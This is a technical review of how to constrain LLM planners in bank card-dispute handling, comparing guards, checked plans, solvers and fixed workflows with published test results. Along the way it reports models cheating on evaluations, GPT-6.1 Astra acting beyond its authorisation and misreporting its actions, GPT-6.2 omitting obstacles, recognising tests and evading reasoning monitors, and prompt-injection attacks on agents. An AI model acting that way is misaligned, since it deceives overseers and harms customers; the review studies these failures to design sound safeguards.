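At 80 per cent, the odds are 4 to 1. With a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours, k is about 0.83, and the curve reaches 99 per cent for tasks of just under 4 minutes. If the 80 per cent horizon is 4 hours instead, the curve reaches 99 per cent at about 10 minutes. This is an extrapolation well beyond the data, but it shows that a 16-hour headline figure implies little about work that has to be right almost every time. Marcus made the same complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when the Mythos figure appeared, arguing that a graph based only on 50 per cent success does not address reliability.

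A model with a 50 per cent horizon may succeed every time at some tasks near that length and fail every time at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If disputes follow the same pattern, a planner may always handle one kind correctly and always fail at another. Retrying won't help with the second kind, so the bank needs results for each type of dispute as well as an average.

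*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's chart in November 2026 with the newest measurements. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is secondhand, but it fits the earlier trend. Models did much worse when success depended on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

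Long horizons are hard to measure precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using then, and the November update added longer tasks.

Rule-breaking can distort the results too. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators counted runs where the model cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on its ReAct set-up. A bank that scores its tests only by the final result could likewise give full marks to an agent that reached the right refund by breaking the rules.

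The tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that they are scored automatically, that they involve no other agents, and that mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR acknowledges all three points. In a card dispute, by contrast, the customer may send new facts halfway through, the merchant may contest the claim, and a wrong payment may be impossible to recover.

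Figures from real work are lower than those from benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. By type of work, it ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates from such data that the 80 per cent horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Still, the gap between minutes in real work and hours on benchmarks is large enough that a bank shouldn't use a benchmark to estimate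 its own error rate.

None of these tasks is a card dispute. The closest test is Ritchie and colleagues' shop, where the best model failed 39 per cent of the time. Models have improved since December 2025, so the failure rate would probably be lower now. A newer test measures consistency directly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that, in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5 per cent of the questions on all five attempts. If all the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would get about 91 per cent right on a single attempt. The same model can therefore look fairly reliable or quite unreliable, depending on which number a supplier quotes.

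Companies seem cautious about giving agents autonomy. A 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, cited by Ritchie and colleagues, found that 68 per cent of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Errors also accumulate over the steps of a run, as a later section explains.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and authorised scope

A more capable planner does not necessarily stay within its instructions. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it carried on without checking back for instructions and did not accurately disclose its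 actions.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made progress against "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, but had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. In the subscription dispute, a persistent model makes the wider search in line 3, but it could also cancel the old subscription without being asked. A bank that adds "do not give up" to the prompt because too many cases were abandoned should therefore check whether actions outside the scope become more common. Neither article says how often GPT-6.1 Astra took unauthorised actions.

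OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then resumed training its most capable systems after a brief pause, with their internet access cut off. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the version before the shelved one. The two performed similarly on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, particularly those involving agent work. So OpenAI seems to have returned to its earlier standard rather than improved on it.

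The new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. In the dispute, it might report that the refund is complete without mentioning that the payment service timed out on the first attempt. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so a bank's trial may overstate how well it will behave with real customers. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which gives reviewers another reason to rely on the recorded tool calls and results.

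## Enforcing rules on a planner without fixing its path

The events in the €640 dispute have 120 possible orders, of which the bank's rules allow only 20. A fixed workflow uses one order, while a free planner can produce any of the 120. The designs in this section try to exclude the forbidden orders and let the planner choose among the rest.

Researchers in business process management described this aim before language-model agents became common. In *AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems*, Dumas, Fournier and colleagues (2022) imagined software that runs a company's processes without a script, inside a "process frame" of restrictions. The frame can be as tight as a formal diagram that prescribes every path, or as loose as a set of rules about which steps must come before others. Either way, the system chooses its own actions within the frame. In their example, when the cooling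 fails on a refrigerated truck, the system adds steps to the process to find a service station, reroute the truck and work out whether to send a replacement.

The idea is now called framed autonomy, and *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) credits the earlier paper with introducing it. The earlier paper was a manifesto, so it offers a vocabulary but no test results. Dumas and colleagues let the system revise its own frame as it learns, unless the designer restricts this. A bank's designer should restrict it for refund rules.

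Four designs put a frame around the planning. They divide the five decisions from the first section differently:

| Decision | Guarded planner | Checked plan | Agent loop in one step | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Model, except where the guard blocks | Model, before the run starts | Code between steps, model inside the one step | Solver |
| Choice of tool | Model, except where the guard blocks | Model, before the run starts | Model, from the step's short list | Solver |
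| Arguments | Model, if the guard accepts them | Model in the plan, or results of earlier steps | Model inside the step, code elsewhere | Solver, from a goal the model translated |
| Retry | Model, if the guard permits a repeat | Code | Model inside the step, code for the whole step | Code or a person, with a new plan |
| When to stop | Model, up to a cap | Code, at the end of the plan | Model up to a cap, code for the whole case | Code, at the end of the plan |

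### A guard on every tool call

In a guarded planner, the model runs an ordinary agent loop, but each tool call goes to a checker before it reaches the tool. The checker keeps a trace of the case and allows a call only if the trace would still satisfy the rules with that call added. It works like a precondition in a step contract, but it covers the whole case instead of a single step, whatever order the model chooses.

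Two of the bank's rules look like this as conditions on a trace, where i and j are positions in it:

```
Rule 1   for every i:  refund(i)
                       → there is a j < i with eligible(j)

Rule 2   for every i:  refund(i) and total(i) > €500
                       → there is a j < i with approved(j)
```

Here `eligible(j)` means that entry j records a passed eligibility check for the disputed payment, and `approved(j)` means that it records a person's approval. `total(i)` is the total amount paid on the dispute, including the refund at entry i.

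The checker doesn't have to reread the trace before every call. Both rules depend only on whether two things have happened yet, so a state machine with four states, also called a finite automaton, can keep track:

| State | Eligibility passes | A person approves | Refund, total up to €500 | Refund, total above €500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go to Eligible | go to Approved | block | block |
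| Eligible | stay | go to Both | allow | block |
| Approved | go to Both | stay | block | block |
| Both | stay | stay | allow | allow |

Every other event leaves the state unchanged, so the model can search payments, cards and merchants in any order and as often as it likes. Here are two invented traces, each with the state after every entry:

```
Trace A
  search payments, all cards                   Neither
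  eligibility check passes                     Eligible
  look up card 2093                            Eligible
  M. Keller approves €640                      Both
  refund €640, total €640       ALLOWED        Both

Trace B
  eligibility check passes                     Eligible
  refund €320, total €320       ALLOWED        Eligible
  refund €320, total €640       BLOCKED        Eligible
```

In trace B, the model has split the refund. The guard enforces both rules, but the customer now has half the money and nobody has looked at the case. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) warns that stopping an agent partway through a transaction can leave records inconsistent. The bank can avoid this problem by also requiring each refund to equal the disputed amount, which blocks the first €320 as well.

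The automaton's other gaps all come from the rules. In the state Both, a second refund of €640 would pass, because neither rule limits the number of refunds. An approval should therefore specify the total it covers. A pass can also become outdated, for example when a missing parcel turns up, and the automaton should then return to Neither. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to a coding assistant. A guard stops the assistant from publishing code until security scans have covered every recent edit, so each new edit blocks publishing again.

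### What guards achieved in tests

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a guard that enforces rules of the form "before this call, that call must have succeeded". When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the model's prompt.

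The researchers tested it on τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests to an online shop or an airline and another model plays the customer. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

| Model and domain | Runs that broke a rule, without and with the guard | Task success, without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 7% → 0% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
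| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 30% → 0% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 8% → 0% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 29% → 0% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the program executes only calls that satisfy the rules. The left-hand figures are more informative. In one test, a customer insisted on a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card that had paid. The prompt prohibited this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still tried to make the refund. With the guard, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. In another 17 shop tasks, where the simulated customer pursued a forbidden goal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 5 without the guard and in none with it.

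The success column shows that blocking a wrong action does not make the agent take the right one. On the airline tasks, the guard removed violations from 30 per cent of Claude's runs, but success rose by only 1.5 points, so few of those runs seem to have ended in a properly completed task. The checks also increased the average task time with the open model Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds, or by 44 per cent.

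For rules that need the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool that records consent in the trace. If the model calls that tool without asking the customer, the guard will still accept the entry. Salesforce tells developers not to let a model set the variable that opens a gate, and for the same reason a bank should take `approved` only from the approver's own login.

Palumbo and colleagues' guard, FORGE, is much faster. Its rules are written in Datalog, a query language for facts and the relations between them. A rule can allow or deny a call, a denial always overrides permission, and a default applies when no rule matches. The researchers tested three models on a successor to τ-bench, with four runs per task. The average success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on the shop tasks. The median check took less than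 a millisecond, and the average run took at most 7 per cent longer.

Almost all of the airline gain came from the 33 of 150 combinations of task and model in which the guard blocked at least one call. Success on those rose by 31 points. But Gemini 3.1 Pro completed slightly fewer airline tasks with the guard, and the share it completed in all four runs fell from 76 to 68 per cent.

A separate test measured violations, which those tests did not report. It used a group of agents that look for links between drugs and health problems. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before it queried a government database of drug labels. When this rule was only in the prompt, the agents made 40 queries without approval across 15 runs. With FORGE they made none. All 15 answers were correct with and without FORGE. FORGE lengthened the average run from 59 to 67 seconds, because agents typically tried the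 query, were blocked, got approval and tried again.

FORGE also records which earlier events could have influenced a call, so a rule can depend on where an argument came from. This helps against planted instructions, such as one on a merchant's web page to change the payee. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, the share that succeeded against GPT-4o fell from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. A stricter rule, which blocked every consequential call once untrusted text was in the prompt, cut ordinary task completion to 33.2 per cent. In the card dispute, the customer's message is untrusted text, so under the stricter rule the agent could pay almost no refunds.

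How the program responds after blocking a call also matters. Elkoussy and Perez ran seven models on artificial procedures of 2 to 50 tool calls and scored how much of the procedure each run followed. In one setting, the program blocked an offending call and returned a warning. In another, it also ended the run after the third breach of the same rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.60 with no enforcement, 0.87 with warnings and 0.53 when the program could end the run. Warnings raised the score for five of the seven models, and four models scored lowest when the program could end the run. The warning setting let a blocked call through if the model repeated it unchanged, which the bank could not accept for a refund. The bank can keep the call blocked and still return the reason, as the `refund_dispute` tool does.

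The same experiment shows why a correct result is weak evidence that a model followed the procedure. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94 per cent of runs but passed only 15 per cent of the checks on the overall order of calls. Some of those failures were harmless, because models often batched calls that the procedure required them to make one at a time.

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's written policy into their rule language, and the translated rules performed as well as the hand-written ones in a test with one small model. Because a model may drop a clause or invent one, Palumbo and colleagues check that every sentence of the policy has at least one formal rule covering it, and that the policy justifies each formal rule. The bank's staff can run the same checks and test the rules on traces such as the two refunds of €320.

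### A plan that code or a person checks first

With plan-then-execute, the bank can check the whole plan at once instead of one call at a time, provided that the program then executes it without changing it. For the €640 dispute, the plan could be:

```
1  check eligibility of P-77; if it fails, go to 5
2  ask a person to approve €640; if they refuse, go to 5
3  refund P-77
4  confirm to the customer; end
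5  refuse, giving the recorded reason; end
```

The checker can run the automaton over this plan. The plan has three possible paths, and only one contains a refund. On that path, the automaton reaches Both before the refund. If line 1 lacked the words "if it fails, go to 5", the checker would have to reject the plan, because nobody knows in advance whether the customer is eligible.

This guarantees that only steps someone has checked will run, which protects against planted instructions and against a model that loses track of the procedure in a long run. In an agent loop, the text of a merchant's web page goes into the prompt that produces the next call. Here, no model chooses a step after the program has opened the page, so the text cannot add one. CaMeL, a published defence against planted instructions, works this way. Palumbo and colleagues describe CaMeL as separating control from data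 by planning first and executing afterwards.

The protection covers the steps but not the values in them. If line 3 took the amount from a model's summary of the merchant's page, planted text could still change the amount. The planner must also write the plan without having read the untrusted text, which is awkward when the customer's message prompts the plan. One solution is to give the planner only the fields a bounded step has extracted, such as the dispute type and the payment number.

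The drawback of a fixed plan shows when events differ from what the plan assumed. In the subscription dispute, an agent loop could react when the search of one card found nothing, but a fixed plan can only follow the branches it already has. A fixed workflow has the same weakness, though its designers had weeks to think of branches, far longer than the seconds the model had.

The program should therefore stop when a result fits no branch, and either hand the case to a person or ask for a new plan. A new plan needs a new check, since automatic replanning without one would remove the protection. That check has to start from the automaton's current state, because starting from Neither would reject a valid plan for a customer who had already passed the eligibility check. The planner also needs the list of completed steps, or it may plan a refund that has already gone out.

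Approving the plan does not count as approving the refund, because the eligibility result did not exist when the person read the plan. Line 2 still has to stop the run and wait for someone who can see the evidence.

### An agent loop inside one workflow step

The third design is a workflow with an agent loop in its "gather evidence" step. In code, that step could be:

```
repeat up to 8 times:
    reply = model(history, [searchPayments, lookUpCard,
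                            searchMerchants])
    if reply is a tool call:
        run it and add the result to history
    else if the trace shows a search of all cards:
        return reply
    else:
        add "search all the customer's cards first" to history
return "unclear"
```

Qi and colleagues recommend this arrangement for open-ended tasks. The program guarantees that the step makes at most eight model calls, cannot pay a refund because the model has no tool for it, and returns no finding until all the customer's cards have been searched. It cannot guarantee that the model reads the results correctly or makes the most useful searches.

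When the loop reaches its cap, it returns "unclear", and the case goes to staff. If it returned whatever the model had found by then, an unfinished search could look like proof that no second payment existed.

BPMN diagrams had an equivalent long before language models. An ad-hoc sub-process is a box marked with a tilde, and the tasks inside it can run in any order, once, several times or never. The designer can still draw an arrow between two tasks where one must follow the other. A completion condition determines when the box is finished, and a setting specifies whether tasks may run in parallel or only one at a time. The notation was meant for work in which a person, such as a claims handler, decides what to do next. If a model makes those choices, the box becomes an agent loop, and the process owner can see on the diagram which part of the process leaves them to the model.

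A task in the box may never run, so anything compulsory should go outside the box or in its completion condition. The identity check should come before the box. The condition for leaving the box could be "all cards searched and an assessment recorded".

In Dumas and colleagues' terms, this is a tight frame with a loose patch. It handles unexpected evidence well, such as a trading name or a replaced card, but not events that change the order of the main steps. If the merchant refunds the customer while the case is waiting for approval, the workflow needs a transition for that, which only a programmer can add.

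### A solver that computes the plan

The fourth design takes the planning away from the language model. A symbolic planner works from a formal description of each available action, listing what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. A solver then searches for a sequence that leads from the current situation to the goal. The bank could describe two of its actions like this:

```
approve   needs:  eligible
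          gives:  approved

refund    needs:  eligible, and (total ≤ €500 or approved)
          gives:  paid
```

Given the goal `paid` for €640, the solver would return a plan to check eligibility, get approval, and then issue the refund. It cannot return a plan that breaks these conditions, and if no valid plan exists, it can prove that. The language model only translates the customer's or clerk's request into a formal goal, and the solver's answer back into ordinary language.

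Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (2026), in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, built such a system for a modular production line in their Hamburg laboratory. A formal model describes what each machine can do. The language model matches a request to a goal in that description, the user confirms the goal, and the solver computes the plan. If no valid plan exists, the solver returns the conflicting conditions. The language model explains them and proposes a change to the description, which the program applies only after the user agrees.

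The researchers tried 23 cases and repeated each five times, except for ten simple questions about the machines. The system answered nine of those questions correctly and handled all four feasible planning requests correctly. In all five cases that needed a change to the machine descriptions, it reached a valid plan after the user approved the change. In one of these, a user reported that the conveyor was defective, so the program removed it from the description and the solver found a route using other machines. The test was small and covered one production line, and the researchers judged the answers themselves, so it shows that the design can work but not how often it would fail.

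The most useful example for a bank is the one infeasible request that the system did not always handle properly. The user wanted a part transported and drilled, but the request named a station that the conveyor could not reach. In two of five runs, the model proposed changing the destination to the station where the part already was. This removed the conflict, so the solver produced a formally correct plan, but it left out the transport the user had asked for.

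The same thing could happen in the dispute. If no approver is available, the goal `paid` is impossible, and a model that looks for the smallest change might propose raising the limit from €500 to €640. A tired employee could accept the proposal. The bank can let the model propose changes to facts, such as which staff are on duty, but should not let it propose changes to the rules.

A solver also plans as if each action will have its stated effect, but the eligibility check may fail. The program therefore has to request a new plan after each result that matters, starting from what has happened so far. *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning* (Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a suitable tool, which takes a partly finished case and recommends the best way to continue within a frame that includes conditions on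 data and time. A bank could use it to check whether a case can still meet its deadline if the first approver does not respond.

The solver can combine only the actions in its description. It can reorder known steps for a new case, but it cannot add a search for a trading name unless someone has modelled that search. A model running an agent loop might do so without that. The solver's flexibility therefore helps mainly in processes with many known actions and strict conditions, such as production lines, and less in a dispute where the hard part is working out what happened.

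### Limits the designs share

A guard can check only what passes through it. FORGE intercepts tool calls and web requests, and Palumbo and colleagues give no guarantee for anything that leaves the system another way. In their tests with planted instructions, most of the attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final message, which the guard did not inspect. This matters for the bank's first rule because an agent can disclose a balance in an ordinary reply, without a tool call. The bank should make "send message" a tool that the guard controls, and keep account data out of the prompt until the identity check has passed.

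A guard also relies on the facts in the trace, so it can give the wrong result if the reason for the complaint was recorded incorrectly. Workflows, checked plans and solvers have the same weakness.

Forbidding bad actions does not ensure that required ones happen, since an agent that does nothing satisfies both refund rules. Elkoussy and Perez's guard can block a call that breaks an order, but it can't tell partway through a run whether a required action will eventually happen, so it leaves such rules to a check at the end. They also found that a rule can reward inaction. They required every name and number in an answer to appear in some tool result, and told the models to answer from evidence or refuse. Compliance rose, but mostly because the models refused more often, and a refusal contains no names to check.

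Kamath and colleagues allow rules that require an action later in the run. If the model tries to finish before taking that action, the program ends the run with an error status, which reports the omission but does not repair it. PolicyGuide, which *STAGE* (2026) describes, goes a little further by tracking the agent's progress through the policy and telling it how to correct a specific step. For the bank, the most dependable method is to make the duty a condition of closing the case, so no case closes until the customer has received either a refund or a refusal with its reason. A timer in code can then send staff any case still open after five days.

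That condition can create the last problem, a rule set that leaves the planner with no permitted move. Suppose the customer is eligible, the sum is €640, and every approver is on holiday. The guard blocks the refund because nobody has approved it, and blocks a refusal because the agent has no failed condition to cite as the reason. It also blocks closing the case. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they leave the agent stuck, and it may keep trying until it reaches its cap.

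Agent-C's solver might not detect this, because it checks whether some continuation would satisfy the rules. An approval tomorrow morning would satisfy them, but the solver has no information showing that nobody is available to give one. Analysis before release can find contradictions between the rules, as Palumbo and colleagues suggest for their Datalog policies, and the bank can test whether each state of its automaton has a way out. Some dead ends depend on outside conditions, so in every state the agent needs to be able to hand the case to a person, with its trace and the list of calls the guard refused, without any rule blocking the handoff.

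## Comparing the two designs by experiment

The tests in the last section compared planners with and without a guard, so they don't show whether a planner does better than a fixed workflow. A fair comparison gives both designs the same model, tools and rules, and changes only what decides the next step. Few published studies do all of this, and their results conflict.

### Rules in code against rules in the prompt

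The largest reported lead for a workflow comes from travel planning. Qiu and colleagues, whose two Alibaba deployments were discussed earlier, tested their design on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a system searches a closed database of flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary. The itinerary passes only if it meets both the hard constraints in the traveller's request, such as a budget, and unstated commonsense constraints, such as returning to the home city and not eating at the same restaurant twice.

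In Alibaba's workflow, code fixes the order of the steps and removes options that would break a commonsense rule. For instance, before the model picks a restaurant, the code drops every restaurant already in the plan. The strongest competitor was *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a Google Cloud system that divides the job among model calls that separately search, list the constraints, write a plan and check it. A program runs these calls in a set loop, so ATLAS also has much fixed structure. The main difference is that ATLAS uses a model to check the rules, while Alibaba's workflow uses code. ReAct, the plain agent loop, has neither system's fixed structure.

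All the systems in this table used Claude Sonnet 4:

| System | Tasks | Plans passing all commonsense rules | Plans passing all hard constraints | Plans passing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's workflow | 1,000 claimed | 54.44% | 38.89% | 35.56% |
| ATLAS | 1,000 | 31.00% | 42.00% | 18.00% |
| ReAct | 1,000 | 16.50% | 39.10% | 10.40% |
| ATLAS | 180 | 37.78% | 38.89% | 23.33% |
| ReAct | 180 | 22.78% | 38.89% | 11.67% |

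Qiu and colleagues report only the first three rows, in which the workflow nearly doubles ATLAS's pass rate. But the workflow's three pass rates can't come from 1,000 tasks. The researchers say they averaged three runs, so each rate should be a whole number of plans out of 3,000, and none is. All three are whole numbers of plans out of 180 (98, 70 and 64), which is the size of TravelPlanner's validation set. The rows for the other systems match, to the second decimal, the 1,000-task results that Choi and colleagues had published.

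So Alibaba probably compared its own result on 180 tasks with other systems' results on 1,000. On the 180 tasks, ATLAS passed 23.33 per cent, or 42 plans against the workflow's 64. This reduces the workflow's lead from 17.6 points to 12.2, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The lead is still larger than the margin of error, but it comes entirely from the commonsense rules, as all three systems passed 70 plans on hard constraints.

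With another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the order might reverse. Qiu and colleagues report 40 per cent for the workflow and 35 per cent for ATLAS, but the workflow's figure could come from either set of tasks. If it came from the smaller set, ATLAS did better, with 44.44 per cent on that set.

The pass rates are safer evidence than the violation counts, which don't fit them. Qiu and colleagues report 11 commonsense violations for the workflow and 275 for ATLAS, a reduction of 96 per cent. But if 54.44 per cent of the workflow's plans passed every commonsense rule, the other 82 of 180 plans, or about 456 of 1,000, each broke at least one. The count for ATLAS is also too low for its pass rate. On hard constraints, the paper reports more violations for the workflow than for ATLAS, 336 against 265, which Qiu and colleagues explain by saying they had written code mainly for the unstated rules. Those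 counts don't fit the pass rates either.

Qiu and colleagues write that the workflow encodes all eight commonsense checks and that a model cannot bypass a check in code. Yet nearly half the plans broke a commonsense rule, and the paper does not explain why. Perhaps some checks were incomplete or tested something slightly different from the official scorer. A bank could make the same kind of mistake if its code compared each refund, instead of the total paid on the dispute, with the €500 limit.

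A workflow that contains the scorer's rules has an advantage over systems such as ATLAS that have to work them out. To separate the value of knowing the rules from that of enforcing them, Qiu and colleagues added all the workflow's rules as text to the other systems' prompts. On 100 tasks, the workflow scored 37.2, ATLAS 24.5, CodeAct (an agent that writes its actions as code) 19 and ReAct 17. The researchers conclude that the workflow's remaining 12.7-point lead over ATLAS comes from enforcement.

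The scores look too low for the measure they describe, which is the average of the share of commonsense checks and the share of hard constraints that a plan passes. In the main test, those shares were 92.71 and 49.76 per cent for the workflow, which average about 71, but the published score is 37.2. The published scores look more like full-pass rates, and the researchers used a significance test meant for pass-or-fail results. But 37.2 can't be a pass rate for 100 tasks run once. The experiment addresses the right question, and its result is in the same direction as the guard tests in the last section, where agents broke rules that were in their prompts, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

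### Longer plans and less predictable tasks

Errors accumulate as a plan gets longer. The workflow's pass rate fell from 52.1 per cent on three-day trips to 24.6 per cent on seven-day trips, and ReAct's fell from 18.6 to 5.3 per cent. If each day of a trip had the same independent chance of being right, the workflow's three-day result would imply a chance of about 80 per cent per day and a seven-day pass rate of 22 per cent, close to the reported 24.6 per cent.

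Qiu and colleagues say that the workflow's advantage over ATLAS grows with the length of the trip. The ratio of their pass rates does grow, from 2.3 to 3.2, but the gap between them shrinks from 30 to 17 percentage points. The comparison is shaky in any case, because the ATLAS figures in this breakdown average 13.8 per cent instead of 18.

The researchers also tested the design on two other benchmarks, again with Claude Sonnet 4. One of these, ALFWorld, consists of household tasks in a text-based world, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The tasks follow a few fixed templates. The workflow completed 130 of 134 tasks, and ReAct completed 122. Reflexion, which lets an agent write notes on a failed attempt and try again, completed 128 in up to three attempts. The workflow took more steps than ReAct here, an average of 16.8 compared with 14.

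ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, is less predictable. The workflow solved 17 of 30 tasks and ReAct solved 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The workflow needed fewer steps, 16.6 against 22.3. Both failed at tasks such as growing plants and working out inheritance, where the system has to discover something no fixed procedure could anticipate. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the workflow's benefit depends on how well defined the procedure is, which seems right. In the card dispute, the order of checks and payments is well defined, as in ALFWorld, but finding out what the customer actually bought can be unpredictable, as in ScienceWorld.

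The ScienceWorld figures are also inconsistent. Those 17 tasks are 56.7 per cent of the 30, but the paper also gives a pass rate of 70.4 per cent, plus or minus 1.9, as the average of three runs. The 56.7 per cent can't be one of those runs, because including it would make the spread about 10 points or more. Three runs of 30 tasks make 90 attempts, and no whole number of passes out of 90 gives 70.4 per cent. That figure may come from a different set of tasks or from a score that gives partial credit.

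### The whole procedure in one prompt

An experiment on customer-service conversations had the opposite result. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, wrote three procedures as graphs: booking a trip (14 nodes), providing technical support for the video-call service Zoom (14 nodes), and handling an insurance claim (55 nodes).

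In one condition, LangGraph tracked the conversation's position in the graph. For each reply, the model received only the current node's instructions, and where the path branched, an extra model call chose the branch. In the other condition, the model received the entire procedure in its prompt and tracked its own position. The researchers ran 200 conversations per condition for each procedure, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent. Another copy of the model played the customer, and a Claude model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Task success meant following the procedure to a clear end, and a conversation failed if it scored 3 or less on that quality.

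| Procedure | Failures, whole procedure in the prompt | Failures, LangGraph | Model calls per conversation | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24% | 8.7 against 10.8 | $0.103 against $0.077 |
| Zoom support | 0.5% | 9% | 6.9 against 9.4 | $0.076 against $0.054 |
| Insurance claim | 5% | 17% | 10.0 against 17.3 | $0.223 against $0.174 |

The single prompt cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much, despite needing fewer calls, because every call included the full procedure. It reduced the failure rate by at least half in all three cases. Dennis and colleagues found that the LangGraph agent tended to end conversations early, repeat questions, or take a wrong branch and never recover. These failures are typical of steps that are too small, as when a call that judged the evidence was not given the customer's message about the smashed parcel.

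Judges can favour text from their own model family, so the researchers had a second judge, GPT-4.1, score all 1,200 conversations. Eleven of the 15 comparisons still significantly favoured the single prompt, and none favoured LangGraph. The single prompt's advantage in naturalness almost disappeared, which suggests that the first judge was biased. The gap in task success for travel booking narrowed from 0.35 points to 0.20. Dennis and colleagues don't give failure rates from the second judge, so the 24 per cent figure depends on the first.

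The published transcripts show a weakness in the simulated customers. In a Zoom case about a silent microphone, both agents told the customer to check the browser's permission to use it. The customer told the single-prompt agent that the permission was off, and the case was solved, but told the LangGraph agent that it was already on. The scenario didn't specify the cause, so the model playing the customer made one up each time. In a travel case, the customer gave €2,600 as the total budget for four people, then objected that it was per person. Dennis and colleagues blame LangGraph for the agent's misunderstanding. Such accidents should roughly balance out over 200 conversations, so they cast more doubt on the explanation than on the averages.

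The lack of tools matters more for a bank. The agents could not look anything up or pay anyone, and the scoring did not test whether required checks had taken place. In one insurance conversation, the agent told the customer, "I've confirmed your information", though it had no records to check. The judge gave the conversation full marks for task success, but the same statement would break the identity rule in the card dispute.

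Four of the five researchers list the company i14 as an affiliation. Some of them also wrote a companion paper that proposes building procedures into small models through training, another alternative to software like LangGraph, so they have an interest in the result. However, they accept that external control may still help with tools, less capable models and jobs that need several models.

### Changing only what controls the steps

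The cleanest comparison is in Lwin and Kumar (2026), *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*. They had models translate programs into Python from COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. The programs came from a standard test suite of 382 programs. Both designs used the same models, prompts, tools and settings. In one, code set the order of editing, validation and testing, and decided when to retry. In the other, the model chose the tools, their order, the repairs and when to stop.

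Each cell gives the fixed order first and model control second:

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Same share in the worst tenth of runs | Runs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% and 96.4% | 95.3% and 94.9% | 90.2% and 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 96.9% and 96.4% | 95.6% and 95.1% | 91.0% and 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% and 95.8% | 94.3% and 93.4% | 87.2% and 90.6% |

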